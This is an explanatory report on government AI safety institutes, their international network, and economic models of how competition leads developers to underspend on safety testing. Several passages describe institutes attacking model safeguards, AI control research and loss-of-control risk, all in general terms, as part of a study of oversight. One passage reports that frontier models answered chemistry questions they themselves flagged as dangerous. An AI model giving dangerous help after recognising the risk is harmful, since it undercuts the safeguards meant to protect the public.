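# How AI safety institutes can coordinate across borders when competition discourages spending on safety

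## What AI safety institutes are and how they came to form a network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and advises on the risks they pose. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, the institutes and similar offices of nine countries and the European Union formed an international network, which still has the same ten members. The institutes' work concerns a few companies that compete to build the most capable models, and this competition can give the companies a reason to spend less on safety than the public would want.

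Suppose one such company has trained a model, and its safety staff have seen signs that it could help an untrained person with dangerous chemistry. They ask for three more months to find out how serious the problem is and fix it, but a rival is about to launch a comparable product. If the company waits, it pays its testers and ties up expensive computers for those months, and some customers sign with the rival. If it launches now and somebody later uses the model to hurt people, the company may pay fines or damages, but the victims will bear much of the loss. Economists call a cost that falls on people other than the decision-maker an externality. The rival may well have the same doubts about its own model, and each company would find it easier to wait if it knew the other was waiting too.

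California alleges, but has not yet proved, that something like this happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It sued the company in November 2026, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

A developer is a company that trains frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) quotes the definition used by the governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, which covers highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A model that met this definition in 2023 may therefore be unremarkable now. Safety spending means the money, staff and computing power that a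 developer devotes to finding and reducing the harm its models could do, plus any release delay for that work. The three months in the example count as safety spending even if the company hires nobody new.

### What an institute does

Both founding governments have since renamed their institutes. The British institute, UK AISI, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A minister told the UK Parliament that its staff concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The American institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency within the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that NIST (2025) presented to its staff as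 a transformation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Its described role has hardly changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, like the 2025 announcement, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research.

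AI safety institutes mainly evaluate models, testing them across many tasks to learn how they behave and what they can do. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as how far a model gets with a cyber-attack. Others measure safeguards, the protections a developer adds to stop users from getting harmful help from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering out dangerous answers. Institute staff test safeguards by trying to break them. The UK government's founding paper for its institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), describes methods ranging from automated or hand-made attacks on a complete system to close examination of a single protective component. It also sets four early priorities for evaluation: capabilities that help malicious actors, effects on society, the security of the systems themselves, and the danger that people lose control of them.

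CAISSI made one of these tests, a chemistry test from autumn 2026, with Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services to AI firms. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, experts assembled 600 realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes, and reviewers with doctoral-level training checked them. Scale then ran the test on about 30 frontier models. The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached about 67 percent. In most cases where models flagged a question as potentially dangerous, they still answered it, which bears directly on how well the safeguards work. The builders did not publish the questions, because models learn from widely circulated tests and then score well without being any safer or more capable in practice.

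Institutes can easily get access to open-weight models for testing, because the developer has published the trained model and anyone with enough computing power can use it. NIST reports that CAISI evaluated one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another recent open model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

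A closed model stays on its developer's own computers, so an outside body such as an institute needs permission to test it before the public can use it. This permission is called pre-release access. British ministers wanted it from the beginning. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, they promised to test frontier models both before and after release. The timing matters to the company in the example because a test that finishes before launch can inform its decision to wait. A test that finishes afterwards may still lead to a repair or a withdrawal, but people will already have been using the model.

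Institutes report their findings to ministers and the developer, and sometimes to the public. UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The Associated Press reports in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the US institute has stopped releasing its research, and that members of Congress began asking in August 2026 why its reports on particular systems had stopped appearing.

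The rest of the work is research and support for other researchers. UK AISI gives grants and maintains Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Several other national institutes also use Inspect, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Not every institute does all of this. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues found that Japan's institute planned to use evaluations developed by other institutes and had announced that it would do no research and development of its own. At that point, only UK AISI had published substantial results from its evaluations.

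### Why an institute is not a regulator

The Associated Press points out that a US federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and then prescribes national safety standards. Typically, an AI safety institute tests models and sometimes publishes the results, but does not prescribe national safety standards. Most institutes can neither demand a model from a developer nor stop a release.

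The UK government said in 2023 that its institute would not be a regulator or be responsible for release decisions. The institute would not declare a model "safe" either, because evaluations might miss the limits of what a model can do. Ministers wanted tests that were independent of commercial pressure, because at the time companies did most evaluations of their own advanced models and nobody outside could verify the results. Testing is also voluntary in the United States. The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised a framework for evaluating advanced models, but it did not disclose the text or the measures that testers would use (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

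The European Union is the main exception. Its AI Office enforces the EU's AI law, and it also has a safety unit, works on evaluations and represents the EU in the Network. It can therefore legally require answers to its questions, while others rely on voluntary cooperation.

Araujo and colleagues argue that institutes without regulatory power could stay small, avoid much of the political fighting over AI and move at closer to the speed of the technology, and that their technical focus helped them recruit well-known researchers. They add that government status still gives an institute some leverage, since a company that refuses to cooperate risks tougher rules later. That leverage is probably strongest in the country where the developer has its headquarters. UK AISI relies on the goodwill of developers, and in autumn 2026 it went without access for 17 days after the White House asked companies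 to hold back new models until US agencies had finished their own reviews. An institute that is close to industry and depends on a company's permission may also hesitate to criticise that company, a worry that Araujo and colleagues report among critics of the first institutes.

An institute's report only informs the company facing the three-month decision. Even if the institute finds that the company's safeguards fail, it can still launch unless a regulator, a customer or a court acts on that finding.

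### From Bletchley Park to San Francisco

The first AI safety institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. The government renamed the team the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own institute the same month. Japan followed in February 2024, and the EU set up its AI Office early that year. By October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with an institute or something like one, including Singapore, France and Canada. The bodies that later had to cooperate differed in design. Singapore, for example, had repurposed an existing research centre, and France had put more weight on innovation than the first three institutes did.

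The idea of joining the institutes in a network came at the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They named steps they might take together: sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly creating evaluations. They also declared a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, which the UK government described in its press release as a commitment to launch one.

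The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched six months later in San Francisco, at a meeting that the US Commerce and State departments hosted on 20 and 21 November 2024 (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce*, 2024). Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was its first chair. Germany and Italy did not join, although they had signed in Seoul, and Kenya joined without having signed.

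According to NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, the delegates dealt with synthetic content (AI-generated text, images and sound that people may take for genuine), model testing and risk assessment. Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore had already led a first joint test. Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million, mostly for research on synthetic content. This research has little to do with how long a developer tests for dangerous capabilities before a launch, though synthetic content is a real problem.

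In the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the members chose four areas of work:

- Research: advancing knowledge of the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and sharing the most relevant results.
- Testing: building common good practice, possibly through joint tests and the exchange of results from national evaluations.
- Guidance: finding shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test.
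- Inclusion: giving countries at every level of development information and technical tools, so that more of them can take part.

The members qualified all four areas with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and described what they "plan" to do in line with their existing mandates. No member accepted a duty to share a given result, and the statement puts no obligation on developers. The four areas do not include monitoring safety incidents, which the leaders had mentioned in Seoul. The founders had set up a forum for technical staff, and governments would have to add something to it if it was to influence a developer's decisions.

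### A new name and a narrower purpose

The directors met again in Vancouver in 2025, alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. The Australian government listed representatives of nine members, all except Kenya. The Network published a research agenda on AI-generated content and the results of its third joint test, which covered AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

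At its next meeting, in San Diego in early December 2025, the Network confirmed its new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. UK ministers reported the change the following week, on 9 December, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Some accounts date the change to February 2026, probably because the Network published its first list of agreed practices under the new name on 13 February, when NIST released *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

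The British and American institutes had by then also dropped "safety" from their names. Names are weak evidence of daily work, but the Network's publications since then have concerned evaluation methods. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the members' February list, under which evaluators should state what a test is for, report their methods so that others can repeat them, and give the uncertainty of their results. The members left open what evaluators should share and what they should withhold, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability can help someone reproduce it.

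In July 2026 the network's members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance, which is meant for outside evaluators and covers topics such as how to choose a test and how to make two evaluations comparable. Some members also work in pairs. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership under which their institutes will share information on frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations, according to the UK government's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

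Common methods help a developer that already wants to test well, but getting a reluctant one to wait three more months takes more steps. Governments first need to know when competition makes developers underspend on safety, and whether developers behave as the theory predicts. The institutes then need access to the models, including those of companies based in another member's country, so that two or more institutes can test the same model, produce comparable results, and share findings and incident reports across borders. A bad result will change a developer's decision only if it leads to a loss, such as fewer sales or exclusion from a market. Where developers would wait if their rivals did too, somebody has to verify that they all keep their promise to wait. The member governments, which want different things from AI, also have to keep taking part throughout.

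## Working out when competition makes a developer underspend on safety

A developer underspends on safety when it declines to pay for work that would prevent more harm than the work costs. A profit-seeking company may do this because some of the harm would fall on others, because it is competing to release first, or because its safety research would also benefit companies that did not pay for it. A remedy for one of these causes may not address the others.

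The externality would exist even if only one company built frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, gives the example of a system that helps someone make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that doesn't appear in the company's accounts. According to the report, companies also have less incentive to prevent harm that is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

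Besides paying for safety tests, a developer with rivals loses customers while the tests delay its release. If it stands to lose enough sales, it may skip the tests even though it would pay for every accident itself.

Safety research is partly a public good, because many companies can use the same finding and it is hard to exclude those that did not pay. Suppose a new testing method costs 3 to develop and would save each of two developers 2. Together they would save 4, but a developer that paid for the method alone would lose 1, so each waits for the other. Reputation can work the same way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that customers can judge an industry or a firm more easily than a single product, so a careless firm benefits from its competitors' higher standards. This is probably the easiest of the three causes for governments to address. They can pay for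 the research and give it away, as Britain does with its Inspect software, without anyone having to agree on a release date.

### One test and two developers

This example uses invented numbers to separate the externality from the rivalry. Two developers share a market worth 20. Each can pay 1 to test its new model before release, or skip the test. If both make the same choice, each sells 10. If only one skips the test, it launches earlier and sells 14, and the other sells 6.

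Skipping adds a 2 percent chance of an accident that does harm of 300, so the expected harm is 6. The developer pays a share of the harm, b, through liability, fines or lost customers, and other people bear the rest. On average, skipping therefore costs the developer 6b. Its profit depends on both companies' choices:

| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | 9 | 5 |
| Developer skips | 14 − 6b | 10 − 6b |

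If the rival tests, a developer that skips testing gains 14 − 6b − 9 = 5 − 6b compared with testing. If the rival skips, the gain is 10 − 6b − 5 = 5 − 6b, the same amount. The 5 is the testing cost the developer saves (1) plus the sales it wins or keeps (4). So whatever its rival does, a developer skips when b is below 5/6 and tests when b is above it.

The two companies would both want a binding agreement to test if b is above 1/6, because each earns 9 if both test and 10 − 6b if both skip. Neither gets ahead of the other when they act alike, so the 4 in sales doesn't affect this comparison. For the public, testing is worth its price at any value of b, because it costs 1 and prevents an expected harm of 6.

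When b is below 1/6, both developers prefer that neither tests. If b is 1/10, for example, each earns 9.4 when both skip testing and 9 when both test, so neither would want an agreement to test, even if an institute offered to verify it. A government could raise b through liability law or fines, and an institute could help by producing evidence that ties an accident to a particular model. But a company worth 50 cannot pay more than 50 of the 300, so no law can raise its b above 1/6. Free or cheaper tests would also help. If testing cost 0.5, the developers would prefer an agreement once b reached 1/12.

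When b is between 1/6 and 5/6, both developers would gain from a binding agreement to test, but without one each skips testing. With b at 1/2, each earns 9 if both test and 7 if both skip, but a developer that skips while the other tests earns 11. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A promise to test will not hold, because a developer gains 2 by breaking it. An outside body can check who has tested, and somebody can then impose a loss of more than 2 on a developer that skips. Alternatively, a government can raise b above 5/6 or remove the sales advantage of launching first. Either change would be enough alone, because in this range a developer skips only when the externality and the rivalry are both present.

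Above 5/6, self-interest is enough to stop the developer from skipping, provided it knows the risk. Suppose it believes that skipping adds a 1 percent chance of an accident when the true figure is 2 percent. It then expects to lose only 3b, so it would skip even if it had to pay for all the harm. An institute without legal powers can help here, because a convincing test result may be enough to change the developer's decision.

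The 5/6 threshold depends heavily on how much a head start is worth. If the only developer to skip sold 16 instead of 14, it would gain 7 − 6b by skipping. That is positive for every possible b, so no amount of liability would make self-interest enough to stop it from skipping.

A developer should not always pay for all the harm its product causes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares a single developer's interest in early release with society's. The developer ignores both the harm it does not pay for and the benefit customers get beyond the price they pay. Its interest matches society's when the ratio of unpaid to paid harm equals the ratio of that benefit to the developer's profit. If customers gain as much as the developer earns, it should pay for half the harm. A higher share would make it hold back a product that was worth its risk. With two developers,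 Choi and colleagues find that early release can be excessive even after a government has set liability correctly.

### What happens with more competitors

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, developed an early model of the race to build the first very powerful AI, and economists still start from it. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets the model out, the team with the highest score wins, and giving up safety raises a team's score. The winner's AI may then cause a disaster, which leaves every team with nothing. If the AI is safe, the losing teams still get something, but they get less when there is more "enmity" between teams. With no enmity, a team gains as much from a rival's safe success as from its own, so it has no reason to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues found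 that more teams and more enmity can each increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed. Beyond a critical number of companies, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in an account by her school, UChicago Harris (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

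The same model implies that governments could increase the risk by restricting computing power to slow developers. When few companies are racing, additional resources for each can lower the risk because some of those resources go to safety, but when many are racing, additional resources raise the risk.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much of the problem comes from the externality and how much from the race. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Developers choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, while 5 percent always goes to safety. A catastrophe at one company puts them all out of business, and a company that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

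| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, with no advantage from finishing early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three under a common rule that maximises their joint profit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

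Removing the advantage of finishing early closes about 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule if each developer still counts only a third of the danger it creates. If Gan removes this externality first, the race accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The two causes multiply each other, much as they do in the middle range of the two-developer example, so each one's share of the gap depends on which is removed first.

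The probabilities are not forecasts, because Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the race so that three developers would spend half their computing power on capability. The model shows what would have to be true for companies to race that hard, but not whether they do.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a company that credibly commits to moving more cautiously leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with the business each company keeps whether or not it wins. With his main figures, a small act of restraint by one company doesn't affect its rivals, and a large one slows them only partly. A rule that binds every developer achieves much more than one company's restraint.

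Competition can also produce too much caution. Choi and colleagues model two developers that can each release immediately or wait a period and run tests. Releasing early wins a larger market share, but it also shows the rival whether the technology is safe, since both developers build on similar methods. If their own tests are poor, each may prefer to let the other go first and learn from its accidents. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, the outcome in the model shifts from a race to release, to too few developers entering, to both waiting voluntarily.

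### When rules help and when they overreach

The Anh Han and colleagues study the race with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whichever strategy has been earning more. In *To regulate or not* (2019), companies must complete a set number of development steps to dominate a field of AI. A company that skips safety precautions saves their cost at every step and moves faster than one that takes them, but it risks a disaster of its own.

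*Evolutionary game theory* (2023) summarises the results as three regions. In the first, safe conduct is best for the group and spreads. In the second, fast and unsafe conduct is best for the group, because the innovation is worth the risk, and it spreads. In the third, which lies between them, the group would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. Han and colleagues see a need for regulation only in this third region.

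A penalty on all unsafe conduct helps in the middle region, but it also suppresses innovation where speed is worth the risk. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), penalties that apply only to companies that have voluntarily committed to safety avoid most of this damage. Only companies that would gain from mutual restraint sign up.

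These regions resemble the three cases in the two-developer example, but a government would be wrong to treat them as the same, because they differ in who bears the risk. In Han and colleagues' model, unsafe companies bear it themselves. In the example, the two developers also prefer to skip the test when b is below 1/6, but mainly because the harm from accidents falls on strangers. A voluntary scheme would then attract nobody, and the public would still lose 5 each time a developer skipped a test. Han and colleagues' results are therefore more useful for products whose failures hurt the maker than for an AI model that helps someone build a weapon.

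An experiment with human players suggests that their relative position matters as well as the payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but built up a risk of up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Early choices, the opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind explained unsafe play better than attitudes to risk alone. The participants were individuals rather than companies with boards and lawyers, and again each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk.

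### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this finding. Teams that learn they are close may cut corners on safety to win, but those that learn they are far apart compete less, because the leader's position is secure and the laggard has little hope of winning.

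Two recent papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh seem to reach the opposite conclusion, because the companies in their models can react to what they see. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two companies develop a technology that becomes more dangerous as it advances, and each can stop for good at any moment. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain threshold. If each sees this only after a delay, a company that stops falls behind while the danger continues, and racing until disaster can become an equilibrium, meaning neither company gains by changing course alone.

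Whether companies race also depends on how much they trust each other to stop. If each thinks it fairly likely that the other will never stop, both race. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each is tempted to wait until it has seen the other stop.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can pause and resume development. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and danger begins when the leading model gets ahead of it. The companies only race when the danger is low, and slow down out of self-interest when it is high. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each company expects of the other. Keeping to a slow pace is harder when companies can hide new capabilities until release, because one that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds.

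In that intermediate range, a developer wants to slow down if its rival does, so reliable news that the rival is slowing down can be enough. In the two-developer example with b at 1/2, a developer skips its test even if it is certain that its rival will run its own, so a penalty for skipping is needed as well as reliable news.

The two sets of results can both be right, because they concern different information. In Armstrong's model, the teams learn who is ahead but cannot use this to reward restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's, they learn whether a rival has slowed down. An institute that tests several companies' models before release will know something about who is ahead and who has slowed down. Confirming that a company has completed its tests should make its rivals rush less, but revealing that two companies are nearly level could make them rush more.

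### Why cheaper safety can bring more risk

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* presents a model by Robert Trager and colleagues of the trade-off between safety and performance, and examines whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer systems. They may not, because a developer can use the improvement to take more risk elsewhere. *Notes on risk compensation* gives a possible example: training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more reliable, which may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous models.

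The two-developer example shows how such an improvement can make accidents more likely. If b is 0.9, each developer tests, because testing earns it 9 and skipping alone would earn only 14 − 5.4 = 8.6. If a free safeguard then halves the danger of skipping, from 2 percent to 1 percent, skipping alone earns 14 − 2.7 = 11.3, so both developers stop testing. Each ends up with 7.3 instead of 9, and the added chance of an accident rises from zero to 1 percent per developer.

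A cheaper test has the opposite effect. If testing cost 0.5 instead of 1, self-interest would be enough to make a developer test once b reached 3/4, instead of 5/6. Research that makes testing cheaper is therefore a safer investment for an institute than research that reduces the losses from not testing.

Competition will usually cancel some of the benefit of a safety improvement, but not all of it. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 percent more productive would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 63 percent if the companies kept their speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 percent, so speeding up cancels about a quarter of the benefit. Requiring every developer to put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, five times the normal share, lowers the probability to 53.6 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule on speed. The White House Accord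 on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan similarly concludes that its audits can reduce risk, but that the accord leaves each company with as much reason to hurry as before.

None of these models determines how much a society should spend. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that US policymakers place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of national income annually, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For comparison, an early draft of the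 paper estimates that the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to deal with Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

Jones's figure is weakest on how effective the spending is. If developers respond to better safety by moving faster, each dollar buys less safety than it appears to. The figure is also for society as a whole, so a company that bears a small part of the harm has no reason to adopt it as its own budget.

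### The case that the market rewards safety

All the race models assume that a careful company falls behind its competitors. But for many products, buyers may well prefer the supplier that causes less trouble. If the same is true of AI, competition will increase safety spending.

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works this out for companies that build services on a developer's model. One of his examples is a travel agency whose reputation suffers when its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. An agency that makes fewer such mistakes has lower costs and takes business from the others, so competition generally leads these companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy's result differs from Gan's because his companies take business from each other by being reliable, rather than by being early as Gan's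 developers do.

In the two-developer example, a modest change in customers' behaviour is enough to reverse the result. Suppose customers can see who has tested, and when only one developer tests, it sells 11 while the other sells 9. The extra sale covers the cost of the test, so each developer tests regardless of what the other does, as long as it pays for some share of the harm, however small.

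Insurers can add to the pressure because they have their own money at risk. This gives them a reason to examine developers, charge careless ones more and let careful ones advertise their cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists start-ups such as Armilla AI and established insurers such as Chubb and Munich Re that already offer cover for AI. It argues that a significant market failure is much harder to claim when both supply and demand are present. It also says it is too early to know how the insurance will affect the care companies take.

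Courts raise b directly when they award damages. Researchers with rare skills may also leave a company they consider reckless, and replacing them is expensive. When b was 1/2, a developer gained 2 by skipping testing, so one that expected to lose more than 2 by doing so, in premiums, lawsuits and departures combined, would test even without coordination between governments.

A careful company may also raise the standard its rivals have to meet. Once it has shown that a safety test is affordable, large customers can ask every supplier for the same test, and a court can ask why a competitor omitted it. The company might then gain from moving first, because its rivals would have to catch up.

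### The assumptions that decide between the two views

Customers can reward safety only if they can tell a safe model from an unsafe one. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that they cannot, applying the economist George Akerlof's idea of a "market for lemons". When all sellers use the same reassuring language and buyers cannot check it, buyers discount every claim equally, and a company that spent money on safety gets nothing for it. The Civitas Institute, a think tank that favours competition, agrees that consumers need this knowledge but thinks they are getting it, partly through SB 53, a Californian law that requires developers to disclose certain safety information. Independent test results would therefore strengthen the market's incentives for safety, so an institute can help by providing them even if the optimists are right about competition.

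Customers must also care about the harm. A travel agency wants a chatbot that gives correct advice because errors hurt its own business, but it gains little from knowing that the underlying model would refuse to help a stranger make a poison. CNAS (2026), a national-security think tank in Washington, notes that a developer's commercial strategy can raise or lower its customers' demand for safety. Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic risks. Even for these errors, he finds that the developer of the underlying model may invest too little in safety, because the fees it negotiates do not cover the full benefit of its safety work to others.

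Insurers and courts also put less pressure on developers to be careful when harms are rare and very large. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there may be none. Damages can exceed everything the developer owns. The risk of a catastrophe that would destroy the company along with everyone else would give it a strong reason to be careful, as in Gan's and Fudenberg and Koh's models, but only if its managers believed in the danger. Even then, they would be weighing the loss of their own business, which is small compared with what everyone else would lose.

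The pressure to underspend on safety also depends on how much a head start is worth. Choi and colleagues name several sources of a lasting advantage: user data that improves the next model, models that speed up a company's own research, and the difficulty of switching suppliers. A developer that delays a release by three months loses some sales for those months if customers can switch easily, but it may lose its place in the market if early customers stay with their first supplier for years. Neither a certificate nor a lower insurance premium is likely to make up for that second loss.

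## Checking the theory against what developers have done

If the race models are right, developers spend less on safety when competition intensifies. Testing this directly would require several years of data on each developer's safety spending, which developers rarely disclose. Outsiders can instead look at partial measures of that spending, changes in the companies' written promises, and a few expensive decisions that the American rivals OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026.

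### Counting people, computers, time and papers

The simplest measure is the number of safety staff. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-governmental non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked nine companies how many technical employees worked mainly on AI safety research. Five companies returned the survey, but only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+". Those employees work on the safety of current products, for example by stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed teams without giving their sizes.

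A list of teams is a poor substitute for a headcount, because companies reorganise. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the group that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, but OpenAI says the team still exists. Even if the newspaper is right, the group's members may be doing the same work in other departments, or they may now spend half their week on products.

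Safety research also needs computing power. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Because this amount was fixed, it would shrink as a share of the total as OpenAI acquired more computers. If the total doubled every year, the same computers would make up 1.25 percent of it after four years.

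OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that the company had repeatedly refused its requests for computing power and never delivered the 20 percent. OpenAI said it was integrating the work into its other research. Outsiders could not check whether the team had received its share, because OpenAI did not publish how it used its computing power.

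*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) gives a similar number, putting the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent of computing power. This is probably a share of the computing power used for the monitored work, rather than for everything the company runs. Monitoring models in use is also different from research into controlling future ones, and it protects OpenAI's own systems, so the company might do it without any concern for outsiders.

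Testing time is easier to observe, at least around a release. Two companies told the Future of Life Institute that the longest continuous access they had given an outside tester before launch was more than two weeks. But testing time can be measured from different points. OpenAI reported that outsiders finished their safety tests only after its own staff were using the model widely. Those tests could still inform the public launch, but they came too late to prevent harm from the model's use inside the company. Duration is also an imperfect measure of how much testing reveals, since two weeks of automated testing may reveal more than two months of testing by hand.

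Published research can be compared over several years. The index counts technical work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, whether from people misusing a model or from a model acting against its developer's intentions.

| Safety publications | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
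| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| All nine companies | 22 | 40 | 41 | 24 |

The other four companies, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, published nothing that met the definition. The total has grown since 2023, so competition has not stopped the leading developers from publishing safety research. But the companies have grown too, so competition may still have reduced safety's share of their work. The count gives equal weight to papers that may have taken a week or a year, and it leaves out any valuable research that companies keep private. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, compiled the count up to July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's staff extended it.

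The definition leaves out papers on hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. That is reasonable for an index about extreme risks, but a company could fairly call this work safety research, because a hospital's chatbot is less dangerous when it invents fewer facts. A developer that counted all its reliability work as safety spending would report a much larger figure than one that used the index's definition, and competition might well raise that figure, because reliability work is easier to sell.

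The sums companies have announced are mostly for grants to outsiders. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund UK AISI created for independent research. Google DeepMind's fund for outside safety research distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation promised at least $1 billion within twelve months of March 2026, but that money covers medical research as well as what it calls AI resilience.

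OpenAI also offers outside researchers up to $1,000 in credits for using its models. ITPro reports that OpenAI's own researchers each use about $600 worth of AI output a day. At that rate, the credits would last less than two days.

None of the index's 37 indicators measures a company's safety budget or the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Gan's model of the race assumes that developers devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety, and outsiders have no company accounts to check that number against.

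### Grades for conduct

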